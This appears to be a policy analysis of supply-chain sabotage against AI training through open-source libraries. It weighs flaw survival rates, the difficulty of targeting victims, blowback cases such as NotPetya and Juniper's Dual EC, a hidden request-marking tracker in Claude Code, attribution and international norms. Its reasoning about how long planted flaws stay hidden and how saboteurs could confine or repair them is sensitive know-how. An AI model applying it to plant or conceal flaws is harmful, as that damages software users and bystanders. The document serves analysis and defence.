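Only 158 of Qu's bugs had an entry in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Most of the bugs were ordinary mistakes, so they are a better comparison for a flaw that degrades training than a list of security holes would be. The data's main weakness is that only about 28 percent of the kernel's fixes carry the label, and developers may be more likely to label fixes for serious bugs.

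Other studies give broadly similar figures for vulnerabilities. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) examines three encryption libraries. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) covers projects hosted on GitHub and notes that its method probably overstates how long flaws last. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) compares collections of downloadable packages for different programming languages. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* traces flaws across more than a thousand projects.

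| Study | Flaws counted | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Qu | About 125,000 Linux kernel bugs, mostly ordinary ones | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects | Mean about 4 years |
| *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* | Vulnerabilities in three encryption libraries | Median 4.2 years |
| *2020 State of the Octoverse* | Vulnerabilities in projects on GitHub | Typically 4.2 years before disclosure |
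| *Open Source, Open Threats* | Vulnerabilities in packages for several languages | Mean 2.3 to 4 years, depending on the collection |
| *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* | 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects | Half lasted more than a year |

Malicious packages can be removed much faster, as the infected versions of Axios were. Malware built to steal contacts unfamiliar servers or searches for passwords, and security companies scan for that behaviour. A flaw that only makes a calculation less accurate would look more like one of Qu's bugs than like malware.

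### RAND's collection of secret flaws

All the studies in the table count only flaws that somebody eventually found, which biases their results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) partly avoids this bias because RAND got access to the records of a private group, code-named BUSBY, that looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits, programs that take advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and the researchers checked whether the flaw behind each one had become public.

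About 40 percent of the flaws had become public, including eight that BUSBY disclosed itself. Another 38 percent were still secret. Developers had removed 21 while revising the code, apparently unknowingly. People had discussed six more in public without recognising them as security problems. Exploit writers told RAND that most of their exploits stop working because of code revisions like these, and fewer because another researcher finds the flaw. Developers of a library that changes every few weeks could also remove a planted flaw without noticing it.

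In the median year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the collection, but the rate varied a lot from year to year. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit survived for 6.9 years on average, which implies a much higher rate, about 13.5 percent a year. The two figures differ partly because the second uses only 127 exploits and leaves out flaws that code revisions removed, and partly because the median gives little weight to a few years with unusually high rates.

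Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells secret vulnerabilities, thought even this was too slow. He told Motherboard, in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that in his experience exploits lasted closer to one year on average and three at most. BUSBY's purchases fit his account better than the rest of its collection. It bought nine exploits from outsiders, and the seven whose flaws became public lasted less than a year and a half on average. Flaws that people offer for sale may be easier to find, or more people may already know about them.

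RAND could count only public discoveries. If a foreign security service found one of BUSBY's flaws and told no one, RAND still counted the flaw as secret. The chance that somebody else had found a given flaw was therefore higher than 5.7 percent a year, by an unknown amount.

### A formula for discovery

If the chance of discovery stays the same over time, the probability that somebody has found a flaw after *t* years is

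P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ (lambda) is the rate of discovery, and *e* is about 2.718. If people find 5.7 percent of flaws in a year, λ is about 0.059, and they will find about 16 percent in three years. If λ were ten times as high, they would find about 83 percent in three years. The tenfold rate is only an illustration, and no study measured it.

| Assumed rate | Found within 90 days | Within two years | Within three years |
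|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 5.7 percent a year | 1.4% | 11% | 16% |
| RAND's average life of 6.9 years | 3.5% | 25% | 35% |
| Ten times RAND's 5.7 percent rate | 13% | 69% | 83% |
| Brown's average life of one year | 22% | 86% | 95% |

Even at the highest of these rates, a flaw would probably go undiscovered through one 90-day training run. The two-year column matters more for a saboteur who wants to do a little damage to every run, because that takes time. Such an operation would usually stay hidden at RAND's lower rate but fail at Brown's.

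The formula can also treat public and private discovery separately. If security services search at twice the rate of everyone who would publish a flaw, and the searches are independent, a security service would be the first to find about two flaws in three. The public might still find those flaws later, but until then a security service could be watching the attacker unnoticed.

A constant rate fits some of the data reasonably well. Ablon and Bogart chose it after comparing several models, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that it roughly fitted their 11 projects. It fits Qu's kernel bugs less well. With a constant rate and a mean life of 2.1 years, half of the bugs would be gone after about a year and a half. Half were actually gone after 0.7 years, but more than expected survived beyond five years. People find the easy bugs first, so a flaw that survives its first few months may be less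 likely to be found than the formula implies.

### Why a planted flaw may last longer, or less long

People who make a mistake in a program usually want to correct it. In Qu's data, the people who introduced the bugs fixed 30 percent of them. A saboteur won't fix a planted flaw, which rules out one of the most common ways that bugs get fixed. Saboteurs who have become maintainers can also explain away other people's complaints, as Jia Tan did.

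On the other hand, a flaw meant to slow a rival's training has to act during that training, whereas an accidental vulnerability can sit in a program for years without doing anything. One of Qu's bugs lasted 19 years in the kernel's networking code, and the developer who fixed it had to run a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes to trigger it. Each training run gives the engineers another chance to notice a planted flaw, and they have a strong reason to find out why an expensive run went badly.

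A saboteur's other changes can also help reveal a planted flaw. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, an accidental vulnerability takes at least four contributing changes on average, often made at different times. A saboteur is more likely to have made the important changes alone. An accidental bug gives nobody a reason to recheck its author's other work, but once people suspect that a flaw was planted, they can recheck everything else from the same account, as kernel developers did with the University of Minnesota's earlier work.

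The net effect of these differences depends on the kind of flaw. A backdoor that does nothing until its owner uses it is quite similar to the flaws in BUSBY's collection, so RAND's low rates may be a fair starting point for it. A flaw that damages every training run would probably be found sooner. But the people who find it may well take it for an accident, so they are more likely to remove the flaw than to expose the sabotage.

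### The operations nobody found

The public knows about the xz-utils backdoor because the operation failed. Any similar operation that succeeded would be missing from the record, so the known cases can't show how often such operations succeed.

If people discover a fraction *d* of operations, each known case implies (1 − *d*)/*d* undiscovered ones on average. With one known case, there would be about nine undiscovered operations at a discovery rate of 10 percent and about one at 50 percent. About 40 percent of the flaws in BUSBY's collection became public over 14 years. If planted flaws became public at the same rate, there would be one or two undiscovered operations.

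One discovered case is weak evidence of how many operations there have been, even if the assumed discovery rate is right. If each operation has a 10 percent chance of being found, the chance of exactly one discovery is 39 percent with ten operations and 27 percent with 20. The number of undiscovered operations could therefore easily be 19 instead of nine, and it could also be zero. Recent operations make the estimate even harder, since people have had less time to find them.

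Soon after Freund's discovery, Bruce Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security that he did not believe this was the only attempt to put a backdoor into critical software, and that he thought such operations had succeeded before. He argued that Freund had been very lucky. If finding a backdoor takes that much luck, others have probably gone unfound.

On a more favourable view, public review worked, but only just. One reader of Schneier's post replied that a "thousand eyeballs" had let the backdoor through and also caught it. Freund could trace the problem to its origin because the code was public. Red Hat's developers had also run into the problem, so somebody else might have investigated if Freund had ignored the delay, particularly once the backdoor had slowed logins on millions of servers.

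Schneier is probably right that there were other attempts, because the method takes few resources and several governments have the skill. His claim that some succeeded is harder to assess, because it depends on how lucky Freund was, and we can't tell that from one discovery. He was also writing about backdoors, which can succeed even if they sit unused for years. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that anyone has secretly damaged a rival's work through open-source code, because a flaw meant to do that has to cause trouble to succeed.

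### What AI has changed

AI systems became much better at finding vulnerabilities in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected companies because of this ability. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that Mozilla used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in its open-source browser Firefox, and has fixed them. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models.

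The spread of AI tools that can find flaws may matter more than any single model. Volunteers, AI laboratories, criminals and security services can all search the same public code. Their rates of discovery would add up if they searched independently, but the searches won't be fully independent, because similar models probably find and miss similar flaws. Only some searchers will publish what they find, so AI may increase private discovery as much as public discovery.

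The new tools can also find old flaws. Suppose a flaw spends three years under RAND's 5.7 percent rate and then one year at ten times that rate, which is again only an illustrative figure. The chance of discovery within the four years is about 53 percent, compared with 21 percent if the rate had stayed the same. A government that plants a flaw today therefore has to consider how good the tools will be in several years. Removing the flaw wouldn't end the risk, because public projects keep their old versions and anyone can search them later.

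The average age of flaws is a poor measure of this progress, because better tools find old flaws as well as new ones and so can raise the average. Qu saw this on a small scale, where bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted 2.8 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for the full record. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an earlier kind of automation, which feeds programs unusual input, had not significantly shortened the lives of memory-related vulnerabilities. That could mean the tools helped little, or that they helped by finding old flaws.

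Somebody also has to check what the tools report. Qu trained a model to recognise kernel changes that introduce bugs. She reports that it caught 92.2 percent of the faulty changes in a test on code from 2024, and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the sound ones. A simpler model wrongly flagged 48 percent, which she called unusable. A typical kernel release contains about 13,000 sets of changes. If nearly all of them were sound, her model would raise about 156 false alarms, and the simpler one more than 6,000.

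The kernel has enough developers to look into 156 alarms, but a volunteer who maintains a small library alone may not have time to check ten. A mistaken report can take as long to check as a correct one, and AI makes both easy to produce. A tired maintainer may start to ignore reports, or accept help from a stranger who offers to deal with them, as Collin did with Jia Tan.

Correct reports of flaws also create work. Schneier expects far more frequent software updates, and thinks that finding and exploiting a flaw is currently easier than finding and fixing one. An AI laboratory would have to choose between installing fixes quickly and waiting a week in case they have been tampered with. In the long run, he expects defenders to gain more than attackers, because AI will also write more secure software.

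Tools that find ordinary bugs may miss deliberate ones. Qu's model was trained on bugs that people had already found, and she warns that it can miss new patterns, logic errors and flaws that span several files. A wrongly computed average in training code is a logic error. A tool that read only the public repository would probably have missed the xz-utils backdoor too.

A tool that finds a planted flaw may report only that the code is wrong. The code alone often can't show whether its author was careless or malicious. People usually need other evidence, such as an account with no history elsewhere or an archive that doesn't match the repository. AI could help collect that evidence, but the search that found Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities doesn't show how well, because it wasn't meant to identify saboteurs.

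In a direct test, researchers would plant known flaws in private copies of real projects, mix them with accidental ones, and record how many planted flaws a tool found, how many it labelled deliberate, and how often it mistook an accidental flaw for a deliberate one. None of the results above comes from such a test. The University of Minnesota experiment came closest, but it tested human reviewers, who stopped the flaws without identifying the culprits. If AI tools are also better at catching flaws than at identifying culprits, they will shorten the time a planted flaw survives much more than they raise the saboteur's risk of exposure.

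## Blowback: when the flaw reaches the attacker's own side

A planted flaw can hurt the state that planted it even if nobody finds it. Suppose an intelligence agency hides an error in a shared numerical library to spoil a rival's training runs. A laboratory in the agency's own country may install the same release and train a worse model. A criminal or a foreign government may discover the error and use it against anyone who has the library. The error may also harm a bank, a hospital or an ally that neither side had considered.

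A government could quietly ask its country's few AI laboratories to skip a sabotaged release, but it couldn't warn the library's other users without alerting the public. Lohn gives the example of NumPy, a Python library for calculating with tables of numbers, which most major machine-learning frameworks use. In 2019 researchers found an accidental flaw in NumPy that scored 9.8 out of ten for severity because it let attackers run any code they liked. Banks, engineers and scientists also use NumPy, so a flaw planted there to reach an AI laboratory would mostly affect people who have nothing to do with AI.

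Lohn also argues that the United States is among the countries with the most to lose from attacks on AI software, because it is among the most advanced users of AI. He suggests international talks about which targets should be off limits, starting with data and models for self-driving vehicles, since weakening those would mainly endanger civilians. Such a limit would be harder to set for a general-purpose library, because soldiers, hospitals and AI laboratories may all be running it.

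### EternalBlue and NotPetya

The best-known case of a cyberweapon hurting its owner's side began with an accidental flaw rather than a planted one. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a weakness in how Windows computers share files and wrote a program called EternalBlue to exploit it. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that some officials had worried about what would happen if it got loose.

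A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, apparently after a warning from the NSA. Many organisations still had not installed it on 12 May, 59 days after its release, when a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the worm disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which would mean that a hostile state used an American tool in an attack that disrupted the hospitals of a close American ally.

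NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms used to file taxes in Ukraine. Choosing a Ukrainian program gave them some control over who was infected first, but foreign companies with offices in Ukraine also used M.E.Doc. NotPetya spread by itself from those offices, using EternalBlue and passwords it stole along the way. The passwords let it enter even computers that had Microsoft's fix.

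The malware, part of which the NSA had built, destroyed data at the Danish shipping company Maersk and many other firms. American prosecutors later listed three victims that together lost nearly $1 billion: a group of hospitals in Pennsylvania, a FedEx subsidiary and a large American drug maker.

NotPetya also reached Russia. The state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz reported attacks on their systems that day, and Russia's central bank recorded infections at some banks. Rosneft switched to a backup system and kept producing oil. The damage in Russia seems to have been much smaller than in Ukraine. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether the attackers misjudged how far NotPetya would spread or accepted the risk, but the possibility of harm at home did not stop them.

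Unlike NotPetya, a flaw in an open-source library can't jump from one computer to the next. It reaches only the computers where people install the library. But a popular library can be installed almost everywhere within a few months, and many of its users will be slower than an AI laboratory to remove the flaw. The English health trusts, for example, had almost two months to install a free fix and didn't do it.

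### Picking out the victims

An attacker could limit the damage by making the flaw act only on the intended target. But the target is usually a tiny share of the people who install a popular library, which makes this harder.

Suppose the tampered code runs on 1,000 of the target's servers and a million that belong to other people. The flaw includes a check that recognises the target, and the check is right 99 percent of the time for both groups. The flaw would then activate on 990 of the target's servers and 10,000 of everyone else's, so about ten in eleven of the affected servers would belong to bystanders. Cutting the number of bystander servers to 100 would require the check to be right about them 99.99 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a flaw with a check that looks accurate in testing can still hit mostly bystanders when the code is widely used.

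In March 2022 Brandon Nozaki Miller, an American programmer protesting against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, tried to target users of his software by country. He maintained node-ipc, a JavaScript package with about a million downloads a week, and published versions that looked up a computer's apparent location from its internet address. If the address seemed to be in Russia or Belarus, the package overwrote the files it could reach with a heart symbol.

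An internet address doesn't reliably show who is using it. Node-ipc could have wiped the files of a Ukrainian aid worker who connected through a server in Moscow, and would have missed a Russian company that connected through one in Germany. Somebody claiming to represent an American human rights group wrote on GitHub that node-ipc had wiped the group's server in Belarus, along with more than 30,000 messages and files about Russian war crimes. Nobody has confirmed this, and it may be invented. There is no reliable count of the people who lost files, in Russia or elsewhere.

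Miller removed the destructive code after about a day and replaced it with a milder protest, which put a text file with a message about peace on users' desktops, whatever country they were in. On 15 March he added the protest code to an older, more widely used series of node-ipc releases. Vue.js, a popular set of tools for building websites, depended on that series, and its users began to wonder where the file had come from. The file also appeared on the computers of people who had installed Unity's game-making software. According to an account Snyk published the next day, most developers learned about node-ipc this way, and the search for the cause led them back to the destructive versions.

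The part of the protest that reached everybody therefore exposed the part meant for Russia and Belarus. Miller was not trying very hard to hide, and a government would be more careful. But his mistake is easy to make, because an attacker who gets a flaw into a shared library has to keep it unnoticed on the computers of every user who isn't the target.

### Hidden code in Claude Code

A dispute in 2026 also concerned software that secretly tried to tell users in China from everyone else. The software was Claude Code, an AI programming assistant that the American company Anthropic publishes and controls, not an open-source project that rivals share. The hidden code did no damage to anyone's work. The case is still useful here because the attempt to identify Chinese users is recent and well described.

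Huang reports in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code* that Anthropic bars people in China from using its products, but many programmers there reach Claude through servers abroad, often at their employers' expense. The company objects to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

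The hidden code worked only when someone had set Claude Code to connect through an address other than Anthropic's own. It checked whether the computer's clock used a Chinese time zone. It also checked whether the address was on a list of Chinese companies and known resellers, or contained the name of a Chinese AI laboratory. Claude Code then reported the results by slightly changing the punctuation of a sentence giving the date, which it sent with the user's request. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* dates the first affected version to 2 April and reports that the release notes did not mention any of this.

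The public learned about Claude Code's hidden tracker after just under three months. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, the developer Thereallo (2026) describes taking apart an installed copy out of concern for privacy and finding a function that altered the date. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) credits Thereallo with the discovery, while The Decoder credits a Reddit user called LegitMichel777. In both accounts, a curious user found the code even though Anthropic had scrambled the list of addresses to make it hard to read.

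Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X that this was an experiment from March, meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team now had stronger protections and would remove the code in the next day's release.

Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code at work from 10 July, citing "back-door risks", and recommended its own programming assistant, Qoder, according to Business Today's *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Anthropic’s Claude Code*. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) had reported the ban on 3 July.

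On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, also warned of a security backdoor in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. It told users to upgrade or remove the software because these versions might send a user's region and "identity identifiers" to a remote server without consent, Global Times reported. Anthropic described the code as a measure against abuse. It told AFP that the code checked a device's time zone and whether a request came through a domain linked to an unsupported region or a known problematic organisation (*China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). Anthropic also said that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code at all (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

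"Backdoor" seems the wrong word for what Thereallo found, because the code only added a mark to requests. The date could appear in two formats and the apostrophe in four, and those eight combinations are enough to mark a request as probably Chinese or probably from an AI laboratory, but not to carry a name or a file. The complaint about secrecy is much stronger. A commentary in Global Times asked why Anthropic had not told users if it only wanted to prevent abuse. Thereallo called the code "not a malicious feature" but had much the same objection, because Claude Code can read files and run commands, so its users have to be able to trust it.

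The check was also not very selective. Thereallo pointed out that a serious adversary could easily evade it, for instance by changing the time zone, so it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual setups. An American engineer visiting Shanghai who connected through her employer's server would also have received the time-zone mark. For Anthropic, such a mistake meant one misleading label in its records. If a saboteur had used the same check to choose which training runs to spoil, a careful Chinese laboratory could have escaped while the visiting American lost her work.

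### Flaws that wait for their owner

A backdoor that does nothing until its owner uses it doesn't have to recognise its target. The xz-utils backdoor accepted commands only from someone with the attacker's private key, so anybody else who found it on a server couldn't use it to get in. Its author could have chosen victims one at a time and left the servers of friendly countries alone.

The xz-utils attacker also limited the backdoor to certain systems, but this would not have distinguished one country's computers from another's. SentinelOne found that the attacker's scripts targeted the Debian and Fedora families of Linux, which people use everywhere. The key did not prevent side effects either, since the slow logins that Freund noticed affected every server with the backdoor.

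A flaw that makes a model worse is harder to confine. A slightly wrong calculation is wrong for everyone who runs it, and the attacker can't use a key to spare its allies.

The saboteur could add a test so that the error appears only under certain conditions, as the makers of fast16 did. They targeted simulations of high-explosive detonations, which few people have reason to run. But training a large language model is less distinctive. American and Chinese laboratories train similar models with similar methods, often on the same make of chip, so a test that detected one side's work would probably detect the other's.

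Some differences between the two sides remain. A flaw in the code for a chip that only the rival uses would spare the attacker's side, but the two sides don't share that component, so the saboteur gains nothing from the shared upstream. A test that checks a machine's location has the same problem as node-ipc, and an isolated cluster has no public internet address to look up. Any test also adds code unrelated to the library's job, which a reviewer could question.

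### Juniper and the weakness called Dual EC

Intelligence agencies want weaknesses that only they can use, which the NSA calls "nobody but us", or NOBUS. The case of Juniper, the American network-equipment company, shows how this can go wrong even when the mathematics is sound.

Encryption needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the secret keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology approved Dual EC, a method of generating them that the NSA had promoted. Dual EC uses two published points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step, the generator uses a secret internal number *s* to produce its output from *sQ* and its next secret from *sP*.

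In 2007 two researchers at Microsoft, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out a danger in this design. There is always some number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Working out *d* from *P* and *Q* is practically impossible, but whoever chooses the two points can arrange to know it. Because

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

a person who knows *d* can see one output, calculate the next secret from it, and predict everything that follows. To everyone else the numbers still look random.

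Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anyone had done this. Suspicion of the NSA grew in September 2013, when The New York Times reported on documents from former contractor Edward Snowden that described the agency's efforts to weaken encryption standards. The standards institute then advised people to stop using Dual EC and later withdrew it. The NSA has never confirmed that it knew *d*, so the American backdoor is still only strongly suspected.

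Juniper added Dual EC to the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. It replaced the standard's *Q* with its own and passed the output through a second generator, which should have made the weakness useless. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) found that the second generator never ran because of a programming error. The paper could not establish whether the error was deliberate, or whether anybody knew the secret number for Juniper's *Q*.

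In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's code and replaced *Q* with a different value. If the intruder chose the new *Q* to match a known *d*, as they almost certainly did, they could decrypt traffic passing through Juniper's firewalls. Customers worldwide installed the altered version as a normal update. Lohn notes that the intruder's other change, a secret password, went unnoticed for two years because it looked like something programmers had left in for debugging. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found both changes. Its customers included American government agencies, and the suspected intruder was China.

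The weakness was already in Juniper's product, so the intruder did not have to invent one or hide it from reviewers. Replacing one long number, *Q*, with another was enough to change who could exploit the weakness. The new value looked no more suspicious than the old one. Juniper's first repair only restored the old *Q*, and the company did not promise to remove Dual EC until January 2016.

If the NSA did design Dual EC as a backdoor, a foreign government used the agency's method to read the traffic of American companies and officials. Even if it didn't, the case shows that a secret key keeps a backdoor exclusive only as long as nobody can change the code to work with a different key. Anyone with access to an upstream project, or to one company's copy of it, could in principle take over another hidden backdoor, as the intruder did at Juniper. A flaw that only degrades training is less tempting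 to take over because it doesn't give access to anyone's systems. Still, a third country that found one could leave it in place, protect its own laboratories and let the two larger rivals fall behind.

### The dilemma of quiet repair

A government that has planted a flaw can protect its own side by repairing the copies its people use. But anyone who has both a repaired copy and the public version can compare them line by line and find the flaw.

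The simplest protection is to leave the flaw unrepaired and have friendly laboratories stay on an older release. Many already do this for ordinary reasons, so it would attract little attention for a few weeks. It would be harder to explain after a few months, when the engineers want the newer features. The laboratories would also miss security fixes.

A private repair lasts longer but involves more people. The government would have to give it to engineers at private companies, some of whom contribute to the same open-source project. An engineer who sees a repair to PyTorch will naturally want to submit it to the public version. The government would have to give her a reason not to, and any good reason would come close to revealing the secret. If nobody explains the repair, she may drop it the next time she updates the software because it conflicts with newer code.

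The repair is less likely to stay secret as it reaches more recipients. If each recipient has a chance *p* of revealing it, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients reveals it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 0.5 percent, the formula gives the following:

| Who receives the repair | Number of recipients | Chance that somebody reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The leading AI laboratories | 5 | 2.5% |
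| The laboratories, large banks and power companies | 50 | 22% |
| The same, with hospitals, suppliers and allies | 500 | 92% |

Real recipients would not be independent, and a hospital is less likely than an AI laboratory to examine what it installs. The government also wouldn't have to tell everyone directly, since one large cloud company could repair the copies that thousands of its customers use. But those customers could then compare the repaired copy with the public one. The Linux kernel's licence makes secrecy harder still, because anyone who distributes an altered version must offer the source code to those who receive it.

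The government could instead fix the flaw in the upstream project, perhaps with a change that looks like routine cleanup. This would protect its hospitals and allies as soon as they updated, and might never reveal that the flaw was deliberate. But it would also protect the rival and so end the sabotage, while keeping the flaw secret would leave most of the attacker's own country exposed.

In one famous case, a quiet repair reached everyone and stayed unexplained for years. In the 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. Its designers discovered a powerful attack on such ciphers and chose the standard's internal tables to resist it. The NSA asked them to keep their reasons secret. Outsiders noticed that the tables looked odd, and some suspected a backdoor. They learned the tables' purpose only after two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published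 the same attack around 1990 and an IBM designer, Don Coppersmith, confirmed the story in 1994.

So a repair can be public for about 15 years without people understanding it. But in that case, the public had no faulty version of the standard in daily use to compare with the sound one. Open-source projects keep every past release, and comparing two of them takes seconds. If somebody found the flaw later, the same comparison would show whose copies had been free of it all along.

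## What public exposure would cost the attacker

If investigators had a record of whose copies never contained the flaw, they would have unusually good evidence of who planted it. More often, they have to compare an attacker's malware, servers and methods with those from earlier operations, which works only if the attacker has left enough to compare.

### Why investigators can name some attackers and not others

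Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, left many traces in the SolarWinds operation. Its hackers used the implant in the company's build system to enter customers' networks, then ran more malware there to spy on the customers that interested them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and a military cyber unit published an analysis of related malware and formally attributed it to the SVR, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2021). The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021) of 15 April reports that American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in naming the SVR, but doesn't give their evidence. Security companies similarly linked the attacks on Axios and the Rust packages to North Korea because the malware and servers resembled earlier ones.

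Early discovery of a backdoor protects users, but it leaves less evidence of who was responsible. Apparently nobody used the xz-utils backdoor before it was discovered, so investigators have had only messages, time stamps and the code itself, which are consistent with an attacker from any of several countries. The intruder who altered a copy of the Linux kernel in 2003 failed within about a day and also remains unidentified.

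A flaw that quietly degraded training would probably leave little evidence too, because it wouldn't need to contact a server, receive commands or send out stolen files. The choice of victim could still hint at who was responsible. The fast16 malware interfered only with simulations of high-explosive detonations, which narrowed down its likely targets and so its likely authors. A flaw that spoiled training only on Chinese chips would make many people suspect the United States. Making a flaw more selective can make its author easier to guess, although a third country might choose the same target to make two rivals blame each other.

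The victim's government may know more than it can publish. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so American investigators can ask an American company for an account's login records, which Chinese investigators would find harder to get. Either government might also have an informant or an intercepted message. The victim's government could use such evidence to retaliate in secret, and the public would never learn what consequences the attacker had faced.

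### What Russia paid after SolarWinds

The public learned of the SolarWinds operation in December 2020, and the United States formally blamed Russia's SVR intelligence service four months later. The same day, it expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington, including intelligence officers, and sanctioned six Russian technology companies for supporting the intelligence services' hacking. It also barred American financial institutions from buying new bonds directly from Russia's central bank, national wealth fund or finance ministry.

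Only some of these measures were a punishment for SolarWinds. They also included sanctions on 32 people and organisations over interference in the 2020 presidential election, and on eight over the occupation of Crimea. The sanctions on the six technology companies are the most clearly connected to hacking. The White House fact sheet doesn't tie the expulsions to any single offence.

The law firm Steptoe interpreted the sanctions package as a strong signal that avoided disproportionate economic damage and left room for better relations. President Biden had proposed a summit with President Putin two days before it was announced. *President Biden Directs New Sanctions in Response to Russian Cyberattacks, Election Interference* (2021), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that American officials warned the SVR would go on exploiting software flaws to enter American networks. In January 2024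 Microsoft announced that the SVR had broken into the email accounts of some of its senior executives.

SolarWinds was an espionage operation, and governments may punish deliberate damage more severely. NotPetya is a better comparison for sabotage because it destroyed data at many companies. The United States responded with sanctions in 2018 and charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, but none of them has publicly stood trial. Most governments could tolerate penalties like these if they thought the operation was important enough.

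Neither case involved an AI project that the victim considered vital to its security. Sabotaging such a project could draw a much harsher response. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of critical AI assets as the most important measure they considered. They probably wouldn't have put it first if a clear policy already existed. Without one, an attacker can't know in advance what would happen if it were caught, and a cautious government might expect much worse consequences than a reckless one would.

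### Two international norms

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on norms for how states should behave online. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) recommends that states take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the products they receive. States should also "seek to prevent" the spread of malicious tools and "the use of harmful hidden functions". The UN General Assembly endorsed the experts' conclusions that December, but the norms are voluntary.

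The experts were firmer about critical infrastructure, writing that a state "should not conduct or knowingly support" activity that intentionally damages it in breach of international law. The passage on hidden functions contains no such direct prohibition. A government that planted a backdoor would plainly be acting against the spirit of that passage, but could argue that it had broken no specific promise. The infrastructure norm might not help an AI laboratory, because it concerns services to the public, and a private cluster training an unreleased model may not count.

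The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace proposed a more specific norm. The commission had 28 members from 16 countries, including former senior officials, but as an independent group it had no power to bind governments. Its *Norm Package Singapore* (2018) called on states and everyone else not to tamper with products and services during development or production "if doing so may substantially impair the stability of cyberspace."

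This norm fits upstream sabotage well, because it covers changes made before a product or an update reaches its users. The commissioners opposed tampering with a whole product line but would still allow a state to alter a few people's devices, for example for military espionage. PyTorch is much more like a product line. But a government could claim that a flaw active only on one rival's cluster would do no substantial harm to anyone else. The commissioners acknowledged that states may find it useful to put weaknesses into products their adversaries use.

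Global Partners Digital (2019), an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, wanted the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace to delete the condition because it could be read as support for harmful tampering. The commission kept it (*Advancing Cyberstability Final Report Fact Sheet*, 2019). The objection seems right for shared libraries, because the attacker has to judge the risk before finding out how selective the flaw is.

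No government is publicly known to have abandoned such an operation because of either norm. A Russian expert joined the UN consensus in 2015, before NotPetya and the SolarWinds operation. The UN norm therefore failed to restrain at least one government that had endorsed it. It may have restrained others without the public learning of it, because a cancelled operation would probably remain secret.

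The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace wrote in *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019) that "declaring behavior normative does not make it so," and called for ways to hold violators accountable. The commission's secretariat has since closed, according to HCSS's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*. Advisers to CISA (2024) expected attacks on open-source software to increase as great-power competition escalated, which suggests they didn't expect the norms to prevent such attacks.

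### When users stop trusting a common project

Exposure can hurt the attacker even if nobody learns who the attacker is, because users may stop trusting the project and build a separate one. As an invented example, suppose the public has a 20 percent chance of discovering a planted flaw, and investigators then have a 30 percent chance of naming who planted it. The attacker faces only a 6 percent chance of being punished, but a 20 percent chance of damaging trust in software its own side needs.

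Distrust can also outlast the flaw that caused it. In September 2017 Reuters reported that cryptographers from several countries, including American allies, were resisting two encryption methods that the NSA wanted to make international standards. They worried that the agency knew how to break the methods, and some pointed to Dual EC, the suspected backdoor in an earlier standard. The NSA lost influence over new standards because of this suspicion, even though nobody had shown that the new methods contained a backdoor.

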